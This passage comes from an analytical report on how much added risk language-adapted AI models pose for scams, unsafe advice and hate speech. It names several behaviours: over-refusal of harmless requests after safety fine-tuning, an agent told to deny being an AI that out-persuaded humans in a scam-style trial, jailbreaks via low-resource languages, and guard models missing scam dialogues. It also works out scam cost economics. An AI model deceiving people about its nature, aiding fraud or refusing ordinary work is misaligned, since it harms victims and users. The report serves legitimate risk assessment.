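Multiplying the share of answers that are relevant by the share of those that are harmful can reverse a conclusion about where a model is more dangerous. Shen and colleagues also tested the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 model after Meta's own safety training. Of its relevant answers, 57% were harmful in five low-resource languages, compared with 36% in five high-resource ones. But only 37% of its answers were relevant in the low-resource languages, compared with 91% in the high-resource ones. Multiplying these averages gives a rough harmful share of 21% in the low-resource languages and 32% in the high-resource ones. The model refused less often in the low-resource languages but still produced fewer harmful answers, because it often missed the point of the request.

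### Willingness times ability

A relevant answer can still be too clumsy to fool anyone, so a measure of usefulness for harm needs to take quality into account. A simple one is

$$U = w \times a.$$

Willingness, $w$, is the chance that the model attempts a request instead of refusing it. (The word is shorthand for a tendency in the weights.) Ability, $a$, is the chance that an attempt is good enough for the person's purpose. Their product, $U$, is the chance that one request yields a usable response.

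A team can estimate both willingness and ability without producing a stock of harmful text. For willingness, it can take the refusal test results, leave out the confused answers, and calculate the share of the remaining answers that comply. For ability, it can give the model harmless tasks that need the same skill as the harmful one, counting confused answers as failures. If the worry is fake messages from a bank, for example, native speakers can grade ordinary bank notices that the model writes.

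Suppose a fraudster wants messages in a low-resource language. The best alternative to the adapted model is a commercial chatbot, which refuses more often but writes much better.

| Invented example | Willingness | Ability | Usable answers per 100 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.60 | 0.10 | 6 |
| Adapted model | 0.80 | 0.50 | 40 |
| Best alternative | 0.50 | 0.90 | 45 |

The adapted model gives the fraudster 34 more usable answers per 100 requests than the base model, nearly seven times as many, but five fewer than the chatbot. A fraudster who has the chatbot has no reason to switch, so the adapted model adds no risk from that person.

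Some people will have the chatbot and some will not. Let $s$ be the share of would-be misusers who lack it and would otherwise have to use the base model. The average gain per request is then

$$s\,(U_{\text{adapted}}-U_{\text{base}})+(1-s)\,\max(0,\;U_{\text{adapted}}-U_{\text{alternative}}).$$

In the example, the second term is zero. The gain is 3.4 usable answers per 100 requests if 10% of would-be misusers lack the chatbot, and 17 if half of them do. Much of the disagreement between the two views depends on this share, which is hard to find out. People might lack the chatbot because they have no steady connection, because they cannot pay, or because the provider has closed their accounts. The chatbot might also be poor in the language, which would lower its ability score for everyone.

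The gain also depends on how the model is released. A team that puts its model in a simple phone app may reach people who could never have set up the base model. For those who also lack the chatbot, the baseline is zero, so the gain is the full 40.

#### How much of the gain comes from lost refusals

The comparison with the base model includes all the effects of adaptation, which mostly improved the language. The effect of the safety loss alone is the difference between the adapted model and a version that writes equally well but keeps the base model's refusals. That version would give 30 usable answers per 100 requests ($0.60\times0.50$). Lost refusals therefore account for 10 of the 34 extra usable answers, and better language accounts for the other 24.

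The two comparisons are useful for different decisions. An official deciding whether the release adds risk needs the full 34, while a funder deciding whether to pay for safety work needs the 10. Each needs to weight the figure by $s$, the share of people who lack the alternative. If $s$ is 10%, preserving the refusals would prevent one usable answer per 100 requests.

Safety work could also aim to make the adapted model safer than the base model. If the team brought willingness down to 0.10, the adapted model would give only 5 usable answers per 100 requests, fewer than the base model did, even though it handles the language much better. This holds only for people who use the model unmodified. Someone who can remove the refusals raises willingness to nearly 1, so the number of usable answers then depends almost entirely on the model's ability.

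#### What the product leaves out

The product describes one request, but harm also depends on how many requests people make, how they use the answers, and what obstacles they face afterwards. A perfect scam message does little damage if the bank blocks the payment. The product also leaves out severity, so a team should calculate the product separately for each kind of harm. A model might be good at writing abusive messages but useless for anything that needs technical knowledge.

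It also assumes one attempt per request, but people can ask again. If attempts are independent, the chance of at least one usable answer in $k$ tries is $1-(1-U)^k$. After ten tries, that is about 46% for the base model in the example and over 99% for the adapted one, so the sevenfold difference shrinks to about twofold. The base model was therefore a better alternative than its score suggests for someone who needs a single good text and can recognise it. Someone who needs thousands of different messages still gets nearly seven times as many usable ones from the adapted model for the same effort, and someone who can't read the language can't pick out the good ones.

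Willingness and ability may also be linked. A model might comply mostly with mild requests that it handles well and refuse serious ones, in which case multiplying the two overall averages gives the wrong answer for both kinds of request. The product also leaves out cost, speed and privacy, so a chatbot with a higher score may still be the worse choice for a person who fears being traced. Both numbers describe one model at one time, and they can change with the size of the base model. The product can show which comparison matters and which unknown number is worth finding out, but it is too rough to forecast how many people will come to harm.

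### People who mean no harm

The risk to ordinary users needs a separate assessment, because it does not depend on what tools criminals already have. *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (2023) distinguishes malicious people, who may translate requests into a low-resource language to get around refusals, from speakers of that language, who encounter unsafe answers just by using it. A parent asking about a child's fever is not looking for the most compliant model and may not know that other models exist.

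This person's alternative may be a nurse, a neighbour, a website in a language they half understand, or no usable model. If the adapted model is the first that works in their language, there was no harm from chatbots before it, so every dangerous answer that someone acts on adds harm unless the neighbour would have said the same. An assessment also has to count the benefit that good answers add.

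#### Unsafe advice in Hausa

*OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B Model and Safety Alignment Issues in a Low-Resource Language* (Inuwa-Dutse, 2025) describes the Hausa case in which a model recommended toxic products, the insecticide *fiya-fiya* and the rat poison *shinkafar bera*. Inuwa-Dutse used the model through its public website, without training it further. In a survey of 61 people, 98% identified the products as toxic and the rest did not know them.

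The published exchanges suggest that the model had not learned the words. It explained two poisons, *fiya-fiya* and *shinkafar bera*, as moringa leaves and a locust, and treated both as food. It also gave planting dates for *taliya*, which is spaghetti. Inuwa-Dutse blames mainly insufficient safety training in Hausa. But more training in refusal would hardly have helped with the poisons, since there is no reason to refuse a question about the benefits of moringa leaves. Better knowledge of Hausa would have helped, and local adaptation is one way to provide it. The case is therefore evidence of a real danger to Hausa speakers, but also an argument for adapting models to their language.

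Inuwa-Dutse's study is weak evidence of how often such failures happen. One researcher designed the prompts, many of which led the model step by step towards a bad answer, and the questions about the poisons assumed that they had health benefits. Inuwa-Dutse reports that the failures recurred on every run, but gives no failure rate for the questions that people ordinarily ask. The study also had no adapted model for comparison. The survey suggests that most Hausa speakers would recognise these particular mistakes, but they might not recognise a wrong dose of a common medicine, which could do more damage than a recommendation to eat rat poison.

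#### When better language makes errors more convincing

Adaptation helps ordinary users only if the model's knowledge improves along with its fluency. In their Hausa experiment, Lemofouet and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen on 10,000 safety examples, then asked it again about *dahu*, a millet dish. It replied in fluent Hausa that *dahu* was an organisation that looks after animals, and the automatic judge rated the answer as helpful and of high quality. A Hausa speaker who could not be misled by an answer in Chinese might well believe a wrong one in good Hausa. This mistake is harmless, but the same kind of mistake about a medicine would not be, and a refusal test would never find it.

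Training that makes a model more cautious also has a drawback for these users. When Lemofouet and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen on only the 3,000 examples that humans had corrected, it refused 40.5% of harmless requests, up from 9.6% before. A user with no other chatbot to try then goes without an answer. Lucas and colleagues sensibly propose that developers publish, for each language, how often harmful requests succeed and how often the model refuses harmless ones.

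#### Weighing the harm against the benefit

A team can get a first estimate of the balance between benefit and harm from a few hundred questions that local people ask. Native speakers, with a nurse or pharmacist for the medical questions, would mark each answer as useful, useless or dangerous. The team would then find out where people would otherwise have taken each question and how good the answer would have been. A model that gives two dangerous answers in a hundred may be a poor substitute for a nearby clinic, but it might still be an improvement if the only other source is a market trader who sells the medicine. Even so, that rate would produce many dangerous answers if thousands of people used the model every day.

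The balance of benefit and risk will differ between subjects. Help with letters, schoolwork and official forms is valuable to people whose language has no other tool, and mistakes there rarely injure anyone. The same model can be too dangerous to use for questions about medicine, poisons or self-harm. A team that controls the app can therefore keep the model and send people elsewhere for medical questions. Withholding the model altogether would also take away the useful answers, which would most hurt people with no alternative.

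However, the benefit of having a model does not excuse an avoidable loss of safety. Suppose the base model responded carefully to a person in a mental-health crisis, and the adapted one does not. The adapted model may still do more good than harm overall compared with having no model, but the person in crisis would have been better off with an adapted model that kept the careful response. If the team could have built that version at reasonable cost, its work should be judged against that version.

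## Estimating the added risk of scams

A fraudster has to reach people, win their trust, take their money and then hide it. A language model can supply words for all of this, but fraudsters often already have the words they need. A team can therefore check at each stage of a scam whether a lack of text limits the fraudster, and whether a model's refusal would hinder them.

### Where a scam depends on text

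*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) studies romance-baiting, in which a scammer befriends or courts someone online and then persuades them to put money into a fake investment. It divides the scam into making first contact, building trust and taking the money. The money is laundered afterwards.

A scammer's first contact with targets depends mainly on distribution. Scammers need accounts, phone numbers or advertising, and platforms keep taking these away. Meta banned over 6.8 million WhatsApp accounts linked to scam centres in the first half of 2025, according to Fortune (2025). OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), a report on accounts the company has banned, concludes that how a scam reaches its targets plays a significant role in its success, however much AI the operation uses. The messages are short and reusable, so one fluent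 speaker can write enough for thousands of people. They also tend to look harmless, so a model has no grounds to refuse a request for something like a greeting to a supposed wrong number.

Building trust takes far more text, because every target gets a separate conversation lasting days or weeks. Producing this text is the bottleneck and occupies most of a scam operation's staff. But a refusal could help only if the messages could be told apart from a real friend's, and usually they can't.

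Extraction relies on skilled people. In the operations that Gressel and colleagues studied, junior workers win the target's trust and then hand them over to a senior specialist. Insiders considered this stage too important to automate, because the specialist has to improvise when a target resists and also manage the fake investment platform. Models can still help with the writing. OpenAI found that staff who pressed victims for payments in a scam aimed at Indonesian men used ChatGPT to write and translate their messages. Models can refuse more of the requests at this stage, because demands and threats are easier to recognise than friendly chat, but an experienced fraudster can write a demand without help.

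Laundering hardly depends on text. It takes bank accounts, cryptocurrency wallets and people willing to move money, and INTERPOL (2026) reports that fraud networks increasingly work with groups that specialise in it. A language model's refusal would not have slowed the fraudsters described in *A surge in scams costs Estonian people 29 million euros* by RIA, Estonia's national cyber agency, who gained control of a company's bank account and made 52 transfers totalling €1.6 million within two hours.

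An adapted model is therefore most likely to matter in trust-building. It could also matter in first contact if the scammers have nobody who writes the language well.

### Inside the scam compounds

Between 2022 and 2025, Gressel and colleagues interviewed five scam victims and 145 people who had worked in scam operations, mainly in Southeast Asia. Of the insiders, 115 were low-level workers, most of them survivors of trafficking, and 30 had senior or specialist roles. The workers described following scripts and playbooks. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% handled first contact and trust-building. The paper's summary applies this single division's percentage to scam labour in general.

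From late 2024, the interviewers also asked about AI. All 34 insiders interviewed from then on reported using ChatGPT in their daily work to polish drafts, translate messages and write replies based on the chat history. Some operations were testing a system that let one worker answer several targets at once. The researchers heard of operations that had automated first contact, but none that had fully automated trust-building.

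To find out whether a model could do that work, the researchers ran a seven-day trial. They told volunteers they would chat with two people on WhatsApp for a study of how relationships form online. One partner was a person and the other was an automated agent that ran mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, supplemented by GPT-4o. The agent sent short messages after realistic delays, made small typing errors and kept summaries of earlier days. Both partners followed a plan drawn from scam playbooks but kept the conversation platonic. On the last day, each asked the volunteer to install a harmless app.

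Of the 22 volunteers who finished, 46% complied with the model's request and 18% with the person's. They also gave the model higher scores for trust ($p = 0.007$) and sent it at least 70% of their messages. A few suspected they were talking to an AI, but nearly all of them accepted its excuses.

The result is striking, but the trial was small. About ten people complied with the model and four with the human partner. By an exact test, the probability of so large a gap arising by chance is about 3% if all four also complied with the model, and about 18% if none of them did. The two partners also recommended different apps, a puzzle game and a productivity tool, and some volunteers may have preferred one of them.

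The human partners were a weak comparison. They were university staff with six hours of training who chatted as part of their normal duties, and the researchers acknowledge that real scammers have months of practice. The volunteers came mostly from a university community, and all reported being proficient in English. They had agreed to chat for at least 15 minutes a day, whereas a real target can stop replying. Installing an app is also a much smaller step than handing over savings.

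The trial supports the conclusion that a large commercial model can keep up a friendly conversation for a week and get some people to do a small favour. It provides no evidence that a model with one billion parameters could do the same in Hindi or Yoruba, and a model that small might lose track of the conversation by the second day.

### What refusals and filters catch

The same researchers tested three guard models, Meta's Llama Guard 3, OpenAI's Moderation API and Google's Perspective. They used GPT-4.1 to write 250 week-long romance-baiting dialogues, covering only first contact and trust-building, and had human experts check 40% of them. None of the guard models correctly identified any of the dialogues. OpenAI's flagged 18.8%, but for the wrong reasons, in one case classifying an affectionate remark about someone's awkwardness as harassment.

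Llama Guard 3 did much better on openly threatening fraud. It flagged 97.6% of dialogues about fake tax demands and 75.6% of those about online sales. The other two filters flagged none of either kind, which is less surprising because they are mainly meant to detect abusive language.

In *The Anatomy of Conversational Scams*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had eight models play scammer and victim against each other in 18,648 English and Chinese dialogues of up to ten turns. The instructions openly assigned one model the role of scammer. The scam succeeded in 5.4% of the English dialogues and 4.1% of the Chinese ones. The researchers warn that these rates do not estimate success against real people.

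The dialogues that failed are more useful for judging refusals. Yuan and colleagues had to leave out OpenAI's GPT models because they always refused at the first turn. Among the eight models they kept, about 28% of the Chinese dialogues and 21% of the English ones broke down, after fewer than three turns on average. (These shares are the remainder after subtracting the other outcomes.) The researchers attribute most of the breakdowns to the models' safety limits.

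The agent in Gressel and colleagues' trial included GPT-4o, a model from the family that refused to play a scammer for Yuan and colleagues. The main difference was that Yuan and colleagues asked for a scam, while Gressel and colleagues instructed the agent to have a warm conversation with someone. They also instructed it to deny being an AI, which was enough to override its training to disclose this. When the researchers asked three commercial models five direct questions about whether they were AIs, 20 times each, no model disclosed that it was.

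The lost refusals in the Hindi case could therefore help a casual fraudster who asks outright for a fake bank message, but they make little difference to someone who can disguise the request. *The use of AI to target regional, culturally significant language groups*, guidance from New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre, notes that people can get a model to write a phishing email without calling it one.

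### Two readings of the same evidence

For organised romance-baiting, the evidence suggests that lost refusals add very little risk. The individual messages look innocent, and the people who send them already use commercial models. C4ADS (2026), a Washington nonprofit that investigated the scam industry with the Associated Press, found ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude built into software for scam operations. A syndicate with access to these models has little reason to use a weaker one because it refuses less.

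The concern is that a self-hosted model, which runs on the operator's own machines, escapes a commercial provider's monitoring and account bans. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes how the company closed the accounts of a scam network in Poipet, Cambodia, after a tip from WhatsApp.

Self-hosting could also remove an obstacle to using Chinese models. Insiders told Gressel and colleagues that they had strict instructions to avoid these models for fear of government surveillance. That fear makes sense for a chatbot on a company's servers, but less so for a downloaded model that can run offline. Several of the base models that local teams adapt, including the Qwen family, are Chinese. A fraudster would not need the skill to set one up, since UNICRI (2026), the United Nations' crime research institute, reports that syndicates increasingly sell fraud tools to other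 criminals.

Account bans are an imperfect defence, however. The Indonesian scam combined human staff with an automated receptionist that ran on OpenAI's models, and OpenAI thinks it was probably defrauding hundreds of people a month before the ban. OpenAI based this estimate largely on what the scammers wrote and could not verify their claims. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), the people it bans increasingly seem to use several models, so some can carry on with another provider. Self-hosting gives a fraudster more security than switching providers, but the advantage would be greater if bans came early and worked everywhere.

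More importantly, anyone can already self-host the unadapted base model and escape the same controls. Local adaptation improves the model's command of the language, which may make self-hosting worthwhile for scammers where it was not before. This part of the risk would remain even if the team preserved every refusal, because a friendly conversation seldom triggers one. Funding work that only restores refusals is therefore unlikely to reduce romance-baiting much.

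### The cost of a conversation

Insiders told Gressel and colleagues that cost was the main barrier to full automation, because trafficked labour was still cheaper than paying a provider to use its model. How cheap a model would have to be to remove that barrier depends on what a worker costs.

The Hacker News' *OpenAI Disrupts Poipet Scam Network Using ChatGPT Across Multiple Fraud Schemes* (2026) reports that the Poipet network advertised jobs for "chatters" at $800 a month, with a $100 bonus for full attendance. That comes to $900 a month, or $30 a day. Gressel and colleagues describe workers who manage dozens of conversations at once. If a worker manages 30, each conversation costs $1 a day, or $7 a week.

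Providers charge for the tokens a model reads as well as those it writes. The estimate for a week-long conversation rests on these assumptions.

- The model sends 20 replies a day, or 140 in the week. The dialogues that Gressel and colleagues generated had 30 to 50 turns a day, and about half would be the scammer's.
- A reply has about 20 words, the middle of the range in the trial, which is roughly 30 tokens in English.
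- Before each reply, the model reads 3,000 tokens of instructions, summaries and recent messages. This is a guess, and the result depends heavily on it.
- A token that the model writes costs five times as much as one it reads.

The model then reads 420,000 tokens and writes 4,200, which costs as much as reading 441,000. The price at which it matches the worker is

$$\frac{\$7}{0.441\ \text{million tokens}}\approx \$16\ \text{per million tokens read}.$$

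Below that price, the model is cheaper than the workers. The table shows how the threshold changes if workers are paid less than advertised, or if the language needs more tokens because the model splits its words into many fragments.

| Assumptions | Worker's cost per conversation | Price at which the model costs the same, per million tokens read |
|---|---|---|
| Advertised pay, English | $7.00 | $16 |
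| Worker costs $300 a month, English | $2.33 | $5.30 |
| Advertised pay, language needing four times the tokens | $7.00 | $4.00 |
| Worker costs $300 a month, language needing four times the tokens | $2.33 | $1.30 |

The lower figure for pay is invented, but workers may well receive less than advertised, since the Poipet network kept records of their debts, fines and salary deductions. However, the calculation leaves out the flights, meals and accommodation the operation also promised, as well as the engineers needed to run an automated system. IBTimes UK's *'Everyone Is a Robot There'* reports that former workers told the Associated Press they had to get a commitment from targets within four days. Shorter conversations do not change the threshold, though, because they reduce both costs equally.

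A self-hosted model has no fee per token. After buying the hardware, the operator pays mainly for electricity, so a small model might handle a conversation for a few cents. That would remove the barrier the insiders described, but a cheap conversation is worth having only if it brings in money. If $p$ is the chance that a conversation ends in a payment, $V$ the amount taken and $c$ the cost of the conversation, the expected profit is

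$$pV-c.$$

If one conversation in a hundred succeeds and the victim loses $10,000, the expected revenue is $100 per conversation. (Gressel and colleagues report that losses often reach tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars.) Replacing the worker with a free model saves $7 per conversation, but a fall in the success rate from 1% to 0.93% would cancel that saving. For wealthy targets, a syndicate should care far more about the quality of the conversation than about its cost, which favours the best commercial model or a skilled person.

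Paying a worker to run the scam can be unprofitable when the target has less money. If a scammer could take at most $200 from someone, the expected takings at the same 1% success rate are $2, which is less than the worker's $7 cost. Gressel and colleagues found that scammers already drop people of limited means early because building trust takes so much labour. If a model handled the conversation for ten cents, scamming the same person would be profitable even at half the worker's success rate.

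Cheap self-hosting could therefore make this kind of scam profitable against people who have so far been too poor to target, including many speakers of low-resource languages. This is a stronger reason for concern than the loss of refusals, but it depends on two things that nobody has demonstrated: a small model that can hold a convincing conversation for days and a cheap way to reach these people. If accounts and advertising cost more than about a dollar per conversation, the scam in the example still loses money.

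### Did poor machine language protect small communities?

The argument about fluency holds only if clumsy translation used to protect speakers of small languages. NCSC New Zealand reports that scams in te reo Māori and Pacific languages have made up a small minority of recorded incidents, and attributes this partly to weak translation tools and the cost of human translators. It also warns that people could train open models on these languages. But most of New Zealand's Māori speakers also read English, so scammers may not have needed te reo Māori to reach them.

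More recent evidence comes from Estonia, where RIA describes 2025 as the year the language barrier against scams collapsed. Fraudsters once gave themselves away with bad grammar or by using Russian, but they now work in fluent Estonian. People in Estonia lost €29 million to scams that year, three times as much as the year before.

RIA does not attribute the fluency to AI, although Digital Watch's *AI fuels rise in cyber scams* does. Phone scams rose sharply in the same year, and the callers may have been people who speak Estonian. Criminals could also have found more victims by organising better. The tripling shows that fraud in a small language can grow quickly, but it does not show how much of the growth came from better machine-written Estonian.

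University of Auckland's *Phishers target community-minded Pasifika with AI ‘help scams’* (2025) describes a more direct test of the effect of language. Over four months, researchers sent imitation phishing emails, in either English or the national language, to 2,000 government employees in a Melanesian country who were fluent in both. Nearly a third of recipients clicked on a link in a national-language email that asked them to review a church agenda. Some said they had trusted it because of the language. The researchers add that spam filters work less well in many Pacific languages because their developers have little data to train them on.

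The article gives no click rate for the English version of the church email, so we cannot tell how much the language contributed. The request may also have been persuasive, since personal requests for help did much better than messages that seemed to come from companies. The test compared languages, not machine writing with human writing. Still, it suggests that someone who writes the national language well has an advantage in deceiving readers, even those fluent in English.

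Scam centres still recruit by language, which suggests that machine translation has not completely removed the language barrier. A 2026 report by the UN Office on Drugs and Crime found advertisements for speakers of German, Polish, Dutch, Spanish, Italian, French, Swedish and Norwegian, as well as English, according to The Eastleigh Voice's *UN warns South-East Asia's organised crime networks now global, tech‑driven*. Commercial models already write these languages well, so recruiters must want something more, perhaps people who can speak on the phone or check a model's writing. All of these languages also give access to wealthy countries, which is consistent with scammers choosing targets by expected profit.

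Translation software is widely available to scammers too. One tool that C4ADS examined combines four translation services built on language models and covers more than 100 languages, but the quality in the smaller languages could be anywhere from excellent to useless.

INTERPOL reports that AI-enhanced fraud is 4.5 times more profitable than traditional methods. In its announcement, it does not explain how it calculated this figure or break it down by language, so a team cannot use the figure to estimate the effect of an adapted model.

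The evidence supports treating language as a partial barrier to scams, alongside poverty and the difficulty of reaching people. The protection that remains varies by language. Hindi speakers have little of it, because fraudsters can use commercial chatbots that write far better Hindi than a one-billion-parameter assistant, and the Poipet network recruited staff in India. The added risk is higher for speakers of a language that no commercial service writes well, particularly if they can send money by phone.

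A team could check its own model by having native speakers hold ordinary, friendly conversations over several days with the adapted model, the best commercial chatbot and a person using a translator, without telling them which is which. If the adapted model is no more convincing than the alternatives, it has not lowered the language barrier, and its remaining advantages for a fraudster are lower cost and freedom from monitoring.

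### Whether criminals already use adapted models

Most of the tools that investigators have named are commercial. The Journal's *Takeaways from AP/'FRONTLINE' investigation into how US tech is abused* reports that ChatGPT, along with Gemini, played the largest part in the two sets of scam software that the Associated Press examined. The software also used other AI models, which the article does not name. OpenAI has described people running models on their own machines, but for a Chinese influence operation rather than a scam. None of these accounts documents fraud with a locally adapted model.

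This is limited evidence that such models are not yet common in the large compounds of Southeast Asia, where researchers have asked workers directly what they use. Even if 34 insiders chosen at random had all said they never used an adapted model, the true share of users could still be as high as 8%. The actual interviewees were not a random sample, and they mentioned translating into Arabic, Cantonese, Spanish, Portuguese, French and Italian. Commercial models serve all of these languages well, so the interviewees had little reason to look for an alternative.

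For low-resource languages, the absence of documented cases is even weaker evidence that misuse is rare. OpenAI can detect misuse only of its own models, and a victim who reports a message to the police usually doesn't know what wrote it. Researchers have also paid less attention to some of the people most exposed. Menon, Vinayaga-Sureshkanth and colleagues (2026) describe refugees and immigrant students as understudied in cybersecurity research in *Linguistic Hooks*, a study of phishing aimed at African refugees and students. A few fraudsters running a good Hausa model on a laptop could go undocumented for a long time.

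Police could reduce this uncertainty by recording which models they find on computers seized in raids. Until they do, officials assessing a model for a low-resource language must rely mainly on the model's measured ability and on what other tools fraudsters could use.

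## Estimating the added risk of hate speech and political manipulation

Someone who wants to stir up hatred can put one sentence in front of thousands of people, whereas a romance scammer needs a separate conversation for every victim. The harm from hate speech and political manipulation depends on production (writing the text), distribution (getting people to see it, including getting it past a platform's moderators) and effect (for example, frightening readers, changing their opinions or encouraging violence). A language model mainly helps with production, so it adds much risk only if a lack of text was holding someone back, or if its text has a stronger effect than what people would otherwise have written.

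### Is there a shortage of hateful text?

People already write a lot of hateful text. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood et al., 2026) examines public posts on Twitter (now X) from one day in September 2022. Native speakers labelled a sample of 540,000 tweets in eight widely spoken languages. The paper estimates that users of those languages posted about 225,000 hateful tweets that day, including 11,000 violent ones. ChatGPT came out two months later, so people presumably wrote nearly all of them.

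The worst documented cases of online incitement also predate chatbots. Tonneau and colleagues list the Rohingya genocide in Myanmar among the violence that researchers have associated with online hate. The main wave of killings came in 2017, when no chatbot could write usable Burmese, so people wrote the posts. A shortage of text did not prevent the incitement. We can't tell from this case whether machine-written posts would have made the incitement worse.

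A model could still add four things.

- Volume. One person can fill hundreds of accounts instead of a few.
- Variation. A platform can automatically delete exact copies of a post it has already removed, but a filter that looks for copies will miss a thousand different wordings.
- Local idiom. Someone who doesn't speak the language can write posts that pass as local.
- Tailored conversation. The model can answer each person's objections, which a post cannot do.

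A fluent local agitator with a large following needs none of these, but an outsider with many fake accounts and no command of the language could use all four. OpenAI described a Chinese influence operation that used self-hosted models, which shows that some outsiders are prepared to run their own. A team can test variation and idiom on a harmless subject, such as a football rivalry, by generating a few hundred posts, counting the near-copies, and asking native speakers which posts a local person could have written.

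### Hateful tweets in Singlish, Malay and Tamil

*Toxicity Red-Teaming* (Hu, Hee and colleagues, 2025) tested how readily models write hateful posts in the languages of Singapore, including Malay, Tamil and Singlish, a local vernacular based on English. It compared four general models with two regional ones, SeaLLM and SEA-LION. In one of three tasks, a model received a hateful statement and had to express it as a tweet. Each language had between 1,581 and 2,563 statements, and GPT-4o mini, one of the six models tested, judged the responses. The table gives the share that GPT-4o mini classed as hateful in the basic version of this task.

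| Model | English | Singlish | Malay | Tamil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEA-LION v2 (regional) | 10.2% | 17.6% | 28.2% | 33.8% |
| SeaLLM v3 7B (regional) | 9.4% | 59.6% | 39.0% | 36.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33.2% | 54.3% | 69.6% | 57.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 11.9% | 57.1% | 49.5% | 60.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.1% | 36.3% | 9.0% | 36.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 1.5% | 32.2% | 15.6% | 45.0% |

Every model wrote more hateful tweets in the three local languages than in English. The regional models were not consistently worse than the general ones. SEA-LION had the lowest average of all six across the three languages, while SeaLLM had the highest rate in Singlish. The study was not designed to compare the regional models with their own base models, so it cannot show what regional training changed. It does show that the general models do little to prevent misuse. Someone who wants a hateful tweet in Tamil can get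 one from GPT-4o mini nearly half the time, and can easily try again if it refuses.

The judge seems accurate enough for differences this large. It agreed with human annotators on 93% of a sample of 400 responses and correctly classified at least 93% of existing hateful and harmless statements in every language.

The rates are less stable than the table suggests. Hu and colleagues ran several closely related versions of the task, and Llama's rate in Malay was 70%, 1%, 60% and 1% in the first four versions, respectively. They say the intermediate versions did not produce substantially different patterns, which is hard to reconcile with those figures. In a separate task, where the models replied to another person's hateful remark, SEA-LION's replies in Tamil were hateful 0.1% of the time in the basic version and 58% of the time in a more adversarial one. An official shouldn't rely on a single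 rate from this kind of test, whether it is high or low.

A high rate is also poor evidence of how much the person gained. Whoever requests the tweet has already supplied the hateful message, and the published Tamil example from Qwen mostly repeats it. The test didn't measure whether native speakers would find the tweets natural or want to share them. Lost refusals therefore probably add little hate speech risk in languages where the base model and the commercial chatbots already comply this often. More idiomatic writing could add more risk, but only for people who can't write the language themselves.

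### How much hate speech platforms remove

Once someone posts a hateful message, the platform's moderators are the main obstacle to its spread. Tonneau and colleagues checked the tweets after five months and found that 20.4% of the hateful ones had gone. Users may have deleted some of these themselves, but account suspensions, which explained 8.6%, were certainly the platform's decision. After allowing for other differences between tweets, hateful ones were barely more likely to disappear than neutral ones, whereas scams were 29 percentage points more likely. A platform that removes many scams may still leave most hateful posts online.

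Automatic detection isn't accurate enough to use on its own. At every setting Tonneau and colleagues tried, the classifiers either missed much of the hate or flagged a lot of harmless text, often because it was rude without attacking any group. Performance was particularly poor in non-European languages. *HateDay* (2024), which uses tweets from the same day, finds that standard academic datasets substantially overestimate how well detection works on real posts.

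The classifiers work better for choosing which tweets people should check first. About half of the hateful tweets were among the 3.2% that the classifiers scored highest. Only 0.29% of all tweets were hateful, so a moderator working through that top 3.2% would read roughly 22 tweets to find one hateful one. The amount of hate a platform catches therefore depends heavily on how many moderators it employs for each language.

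Tonneau and colleagues simulated this process using the numbers of moderators that X has reported. The simulated moderators prevented an average of 24.5% of exposure to hateful tweets across six languages. Exposure fell meaningfully in English, French and German, but Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese remained effectively unmoderated. About 1,000 moderators could prevent much of the exposure in German, while Arabic would need at least ten times as many. X reported no figures for Indonesian or Turkish. These are simulations, and actual removal rates did not differ detectably between languages, perhaps because removal was rare in all of them.

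None of the eight is a low-resource language, and the evidence for smaller languages is much less precise. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) reports that how well detection works depends heavily on the language, based on AfriHate, a collection of hate speech in 15 African languages that native speakers labelled. Resources built for a single language don't fully cover mixed speech, such as Hindi with English. *Confronting Abusive Language Online* (2020) reported that Facebook's hate speech detection worked in only 40 languages at the time. Platforms also have little financial reason to improve. *Think Outside the Data* (2025) cites a 2021 figure that Meta spent 87% of its global misinformation budget on the United States, where 10% of its users lived.

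Stricter filters could remove more legitimate posts. AfriHate describes cases in the Global South where platforms left hate online and others where they censored legitimate posts because a filter had spotted a keyword out of context. Translating posts into English before classifying them may work better. Lemofouet and colleagues cite a study in which this outperformed multilingual classifiers in most low-resource languages. Classifiers could still miss hate if translation softens the wording, which happened when researchers translated harmful requests into Hausa.

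### Why the same post is riskier where detection is weak

Suppose a model adds $n$ hateful posts, and each would get $v$ views if it stayed online. If moderation prevents a share $d$ of those views, and each remaining view does harm $h$ on average, then

$$\text{added harm} = n\,v\,(1-d)\,h.$$

A thousand posts with 100 potential views each would get 20,000 views on a platform that prevents 80% of exposure, 75,500 at the simulation's average of 24.5%, and 100,000 with no moderation. The same posts are therefore five times as harmful without moderation as with very good moderation, but only about 1.3 times as harmful as with average moderation. Speakers of a low-resource language are much worse off than speakers of a language with well-staffed moderation, but only slightly worse off than speakers of most other languages.

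The average may overstate how well moderation protects against additional posts. If moderators are working at full capacity and the number of hateful posts doubles, the share they catch falls by about half. In a language with only a few moderators, a modest campaign could overwhelm them.

Posts compete for readers, so $v$ usually falls as $n$ rises, and a thousand posts from new accounts with no followers may get hardly any views. Distribution then limits reach more than the supply of text does, so a model that writes ten times as much adds very little. The supply of text is more likely to be the limit for someone who already has an audience, such as the owner of a popular page who wants to reach speakers of a neighbouring language.

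To find out what limits the spread of hate speech in a language, an official can ask platforms how many moderators read it and how quickly they act, and check whether hateful posts come from a few popular accounts or many small ones. If a few accounts reach most of the readers, acting against them will probably do more to reduce exposure than restoring a small model's refusals. Hiring moderators may also be affordable. Tonneau and colleagues estimate that preventing 80% of exposure to hateful posts in German would cost about $21 million a year, less than half the maximum fine under the German law in force at the time.

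### Can a small model change people's minds?

Political persuasion depends more on the quality of the text, and the best evidence on it weakens the claim that small models are harmless. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with political statements from 0 to 100 before and after discussing the issue with one of 19 models instructed to persuade them. The persuasive effect is the difference between their average final rating and that of a control group that had no such conversation.

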